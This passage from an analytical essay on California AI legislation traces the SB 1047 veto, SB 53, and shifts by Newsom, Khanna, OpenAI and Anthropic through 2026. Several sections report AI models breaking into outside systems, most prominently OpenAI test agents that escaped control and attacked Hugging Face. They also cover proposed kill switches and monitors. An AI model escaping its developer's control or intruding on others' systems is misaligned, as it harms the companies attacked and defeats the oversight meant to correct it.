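After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, wrote to Pelosi and the other House Democrats who had opposed the bill. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes the letter, which urged them to pass national protections for AI whistleblowers. The group argued that restrictive contracts were keeping employees from telling federal officials about dangers. Congress did not pass such protections that year, but California included whistleblower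 protections, public reporting and CalCompute in SB 53 in 2025, according to the California State Senate.

### Explanations for their opposition

Geography is the most obvious explanation, though local employers explain the positions of the four Bay Area members better than those of the other five. Pelosi's San Francisco was home to OpenAI and Anthropic. Khanna opened his statement with the words "As the representative from Silicon Valley", and Lofgren and Eshoo represented neighboring districts. Of the others, Peters came from San Diego, Bera from the Sacramento area, Correa from Orange County, and Barragán and Cárdenas from greater Los Angeles.

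Lofgren and Eshoo said they had relied on the science committee's Democratic staff, whom they described as mostly scientists, engineers and legal and policy experts. The staff regularly consulted academics, government officials and companies, and wrote a memo for Lofgren on the August amendments. Pelosi named Li as the expert to follow. Li wanted rules that would encourage open-source development, and had warned in Fortune on August 6, the day before Lofgren's letter, that SB 1047 would harm innovation across the country.

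Many companies and investors also opposed the bill, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. On August 2, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Gandhi was right that the members' arguments resembled the industry's, but so did those of Li and other academics, and the resemblance does not show who persuaded whom.

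There is clearer evidence that the industry used the Democrats' arguments. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, listed all eight signatories in its statement against the bill. NetChoice cited their letter when it asked for a veto, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites both Lofgren's first letter and Khanna's statement. Objections from Democrats in Congress were useful to business groups lobbying a Democratic governor.

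Neither Wiener nor Gandhi claimed in his reply that campaign donations had influenced the members. That explanation is speculation without evidence linking particular donations to the letters.

Politico reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position on the bill "has nothing to do with elections". San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also wrote that the bill needed more work.

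### Where the signatories stand now

Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. Among those who stayed, Peters and Khanna have since backed federal rules on catastrophic risk.

Peters co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. He said Congress had to act "before this technology outruns us" and praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This is consistent with the 2024 letters' preference for federal action.

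The dangers in that bill are similar to those in SB 1047. Its text defines catastrophic risk partly as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Peters had thus accepted a law about much the same risks that the eight had called hypothetical.

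Khanna has moved further. In September 2025 he was still talking mainly about jobs, free speech and democracy, and complained that nobody had asked him a question about AI in 2024, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). A year later he told CNBC that there was "actually a civilizational extinction risk" and described a planned bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, sets out its main provisions, which are much stricter than those of the bill he had opposed:

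| | SB 1047 | Khanna's planned bill |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train or deploy a model | Not required | A license from a new federal agency |
| Audits | An independent auditor every year | Independent auditors inside every frontier lab |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | Federal standards for kill switches, with criminal penalties for employees who disable them |
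| Models that improve themselves | No specific ban | Banned until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves |

Khanna's plan would also require AI companies to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. He said he had based it on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including MIRI, and not on what AI executives wanted.

His two positions are not strictly contradictory, since in 2024 he objected to a state bill "as currently written" and his own plan is federal. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which partly addresses his concern about small businesses. But SB 1047 also concentrated on the largest developers and required less of them, so that concern does not explain why he opposed the bill and proposed the agency. His public account of the danger has changed, as the risks he named in August 2024 did not include weapons, cyberattacks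 or loss of control.

Khanna has kept his earlier concerns about jobs and added others. At an unofficial hearing in December 2026, where MIRI's chief executive was one of three witnesses, he said Congress had to regulate and tax AI to protect workers, and warned that terrorists and other non-state groups could use it to develop biological weapons. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, also wants a treaty with Beijing that would pause work on self-improving AI and on AI that exceeds human abilities, with compulsory audits, kill switches and checks on compliance. He conceded that such a treaty was unlikely soon with Trump in the White House, and proposed starting with cooperation to protect the internet from AI-driven attacks.

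## Newsom's veto in 2024 and the law he signed in 2025

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener also wrote. By the fall of 2026, after AI models had broken into real companies, Newsom was asking state officials how to require several of the measures he had vetoed.

### What Newsom objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill covered models based on the amount and cost of the computing used to train them. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

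Newsom was right that a size threshold misses some dangerous models. Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for biology models for this reason, but SB 1047 did not. Newsom's point looked stronger four months after the veto, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, although DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with roughly a thirtieth of the computing in SB 1047's threshold.

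Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models is a reason to write a broader bill. The bill would still have set safety rules for those models, while the veto left models of any size without state rules. Covering small models would also have applied the rules to the startups and university labs that many of the bill's opponents wanted to protect, and Newsom did not say how he would avoid this.

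His second objection was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wrote that it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

Regulating AI by use, the approach in Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, works well for present harms. It works much less well for catastrophic risk, because a developer can't know what every user will do with a general-purpose model, and someone who steals one will ignore limits on its use. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental versions in an internal test, so a rule about deployment would not have covered them.

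The remark about basic functions was also somewhat unfair. SB 1047 imposed duties for training and releasing a model, not for each thing the model did. A company would have needed one safety plan for its model and nothing extra for simple uses such as writing birthday poems.

Newsom also wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI's abilities and dangers are developing. Lofgren had similarly complained that the science was immature. Newsom pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies' work on threats to California's infrastructure, though neither could force developers to do anything.

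### What he conceded about catastrophic risk

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences that the state could enforce. He described catastrophic risk more plainly than the Democratic platform or Harris's campaign speeches did.

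He also rejected the bill's opponents' arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. Pelosi, Lofgren and Eshoo got the veto they wanted, but Newsom did not base it on their argument that Washington should handle the subject.

The message does not mention open models either. Twelve days earlier, Newsom had told a Salesforce conference in San Francisco that the bill could have a chilling effect on open-source developers. He may have thought the August amendments had dealt with the problem, or preferred to give other reasons for the veto.

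The same day, he directed the state's Office of Emergency Services to extend its work on AI threats to infrastructure. The office was already analyzing energy risks with frontier AI companies and would study water systems over the next year and communications soon after, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024).

### The AI bills he signed that season

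The governor's announcement says he signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, the figure Samp gave Roll Call, but it lists 18. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law*, also counts 18. They fall into eight rough groups:

| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | 4 | Extend child pornography laws to AI images, make it a crime to distribute realistic sexual fakes of someone that cause serious distress, and make social media platforms take reports of them |
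| Elections | 3 | Restrict deceptive AI content near elections and require labels on altered political ads |
| Data and labeling | 3 | Make developers disclose training data and mark AI content, and clarify that privacy law covers data inside AI systems |
| Performers | 2 | Limit digital copies of living and dead performers |
| Health care | 2 | Keep insurers' software from replacing clinicians' decisions, and tell patients when AI wrote a message |
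| Schools | 2 | Put AI literacy on the agenda for the curriculum and study AI in education |
| State government | 1 | Requires a risk analysis for infrastructure and disclosure when the state uses AI to communicate |
| Definition | 1 | Defines "artificial intelligence" in state law |

The first five groups, 14 bills in all, mostly address present harms. Only SB 896, the state government bill, concerns catastrophic risk. The governor's office said the infrastructure threats it covers include some that could cause mass casualties. The bill assigns work to state officials and imposes no safety duties on developers.

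These laws address problems similar to those in three of Harris's four London examples. The health insurance law, SB 1120, requires software to consider a patient's own medical history and circumstances. It probably would not help Californians in Medicare Advantage, the program involved in the best-documented cases, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans. Two of the laws on sexual images would help the woman whose partner threatens her with deepfakes. The three election laws were meant to help voters tell fact from fiction, but a federal judge blocked one within days and ruled against two in August 2025. No bill on the list deals with facial recognition or discrimination in hiring and housing. Bauer-Kahan's discrimination bill had stalled in the legislature and never reached Newsom.

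Newsom could therefore point to a good record on present harms, and most of those laws bind private companies or individuals. On catastrophic risk, he had agreed that the danger was real and signed a bill requiring a study.

### Wiener's answer, and who lobbied

*California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* quotes Wiener's reply that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He also complained that Congress was paralyzed on technology. He was nearly right about the restrictions, since the reporting duty Biden had imposed was binding but required only disclosure.

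Legislators did not try to override the veto. An override required two thirds of each chamber, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had passed with 30 and 48, so Wiener would have needed six more Assembly members willing to defy a governor of their own party.

Much of the lobbying over SB 1047 took place in public letters. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the business associations opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce had urged Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and thanked him afterward. Its president said that efforts to promote AI safety were critical but that this bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

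SB 1047's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had support from Hollywood, prominent scientists and some people in the AI industry. Anthropic told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking him to approve the bill. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said in the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto threw away the country's "most promising opportunity"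 for responsible guardrails.

None of this shows why Newsom decided as he did. He praised California's AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good, a concern the industry had raised with him. But a governor with so many AI companies in his state might have had that concern anyway, and he did not repeat the industry's claims that companies would leave or that Congress should act instead.

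### The expert group and its 2025 report

Newsom promised to replace the vetoed bill with something better informed and named three people to help: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of SB 1047 had some reason to distrust Li's appointment, because she had campaigned against the bill and Pelosi had cited her as an authority.

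The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025. It did not judge any particular bill, but it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that independent experts be able to test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. It used the history of tobacco to show what can happen when an industry keeps evidence of danger to itself. It also found that evidence that AI could contribute to biological and other weapons had grown in the three months since the draft.

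The report only partly supported Newsom on thresholds. It warned against relying on computing power alone but described it as the most attractive of the simple cost-based measures, and recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. SB 1047 had already combined computing power with cost, but cost depends so heavily on computing power that the cost test added little information about danger.

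### SB 53 compared with the vetoed bill

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the experts' recommendations. It took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus expensive fine-tuned versions | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
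| Testing | Test before release, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish an approach to testing and follow it, with no separate ban on release |
| Audits | An independent auditor every year | Not required |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Publication | Safety plan and audit reports, with redactions | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
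| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Liability | A duty of reasonable care, with damages available to the attorney general | No new duty of care |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of a model's computing cost, and 30% for later violations, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

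SB 53 therefore requires companies to explain and keep their safety promises, but lets them decide how demanding those promises are. A company can owe a penalty for violating its published framework, but a vague framework is much harder to violate than a strict one. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, a standard that companies did not set themselves, so a court could have found a company's safety plan inadequate even if the company had followed it fully.

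SB 53 is tougher in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty before anyone gets hurt. But the penalty is small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

The law also fits poorly with Newsom's reasons for the veto. He had objected to choosing models by size, yet SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a test of the developer's size. As of 2026, the law still doesn't cover the small, specialized models that worried him in 2024. He had also asked for attention to how companies use AI, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. The main change was in how much the state demanded of developers, so the burden on them probably mattered more to his decision than his veto message suggests.

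Lobbying weakened SB 53 on its way through the legislature, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final version dropped that requirement. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) presents this as a serious gap. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

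SB 53 is close to what Lofgren and Eshoo had said they could accept in 2024. It includes some form of every part of SB 1047 that Lofgren had praised, but not the rules on liability and shutdown. It is still a state law, which went against their wishes. It also covers only a handful of rich companies, so their worry that such firms might gain influence over regulators applies here too.

### How the companies changed position

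OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53 the next year, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development, and monitoring of models during training and testing to catch events such as break-ins.

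The request came a month after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had just said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. The company said it had paused some internal work on the model until it could improve security. It described the new precautions as costly and said they had delayed its research.

Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, saw a possible commercial motive. If every developer had to pay for such monitoring, OpenAI could afford it more easily than smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had written to Newsom in 2025 that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. Kimura said the rules might also be necessary.

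The commercial explanation is weaker than it looks. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a stricter version would not affect most startups unless legislators also lowered that threshold. It would apply to OpenAI's largest rivals, but they can also afford to comply. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI expected new rules after the attack and wanted to help write them.

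Anthropic changed its position earlier and by less. It cautiously favored the amended SB 1047, then endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for outside monitoring of developers, and several other industry leaders endorsed this. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now say they will accept outside monitors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). SB 1047 would have required outside monitoring for the largest models from January 2026.

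### Disputes over compliance in 2026

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the special safeguards that OpenAI's published framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had treated the model as high risk, and SB 53 makes the framework's commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

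In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time over Astra. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The campaign group's allegations are unproven, but they show that publication gives outsiders something to check, which was one of the better arguments for a transparency law. However, a watchdog can only complain, because SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

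The Hugging Face attack exposed a larger weakness in SB 53. California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Loss of control over a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model's break-in at another company usually does not qualify if nobody is hurt. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, which might have required a report.

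The office of Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, announced a formal investigation anyway in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for testing, missed signs that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company gave little in response to subpoenas beyond public material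 and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The first claim has some merit, since models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also broken into outside systems. It is a weaker legal defense, because a court will mainly consider whether OpenAI took adequate precautions.

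The cover of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Nuisance law lets the state ask a court to stop a dangerous activity that no legislator foresaw, but it gives companies little guidance in advance. Some opponents of SB 1047 had complained that "reasonable care" was too uncertain a standard for developers, but without a clear statute, OpenAI now has to defend itself under broader and older standards.

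### Newsom's return to audits and shutdown

Newsom's position shifted quickly in September 2026. On September 9 he signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate system of standards. The laws prepare for compulsory audits but don't require developers to hire an auditor.

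Nine days later, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. He wanted advice on four subjects:

- requiring outside evaluation of models
- having independent experts verify companies' safety frameworks
- requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies
- making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

SB 1047 had contained versions of all four. Lost Coast Outpost linked the order to growing public alarm after the hacking incidents and to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill all humans". It also noted that Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028, so he has both new evidence and a political reason to change course.

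Newsom appointed four new advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. One of the proposals before them was to place independent monitors inside frontier AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

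Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. One would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That goes further than SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) uses a headline about "mandatory safety standards" to present the plan as a continuation of his earlier work.

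Newsom deserves some credit for consistency. In 2024 he said he wanted enforceable rules based on evidence, and by 2026 there was much more evidence. But most of what he now wants was in the bill he vetoed in 2024, and a shutdown requirement did not depend on knowing exactly how AI would develop. His recommendations are also not binding. His term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will decide what happens to them unless Newsom calls the special legislative session he has said he might.

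### Wiener's election to Pelosi's seat

By then Wiener had been elected to the House. Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, conceded to him on November 4, 2026, in the race for the seat Pelosi will leave in January, according to Torrez and Seldon (2026), in *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Pelosi had endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*.

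Pelosi had also opposed SB 1047 before the endorsement, but that sequence is not evidence that the endorsement continued the dispute over the bill. She and Wiener had many years of history in San Francisco politics, and she could have preferred one candidate to another for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI was nevertheless part of Wiener's public identity, and the Hugging Face attack put his vetoed bill back in the news two months before the vote. His AI record also attracted some money. When he entered the race in October 2025, people worried about catastrophic risk circulated appeals for donations to his campaign, though the appeals don't show how much donors gave or whether the money affected the result. Many San Franciscans knew Wiener better for his housing bills, so his victory is weak evidence that voters chose him because of AI. It does show that a Democrat could take on OpenAI, Google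 and Meta over SB 1047 and still win in the city at the center of the industry.
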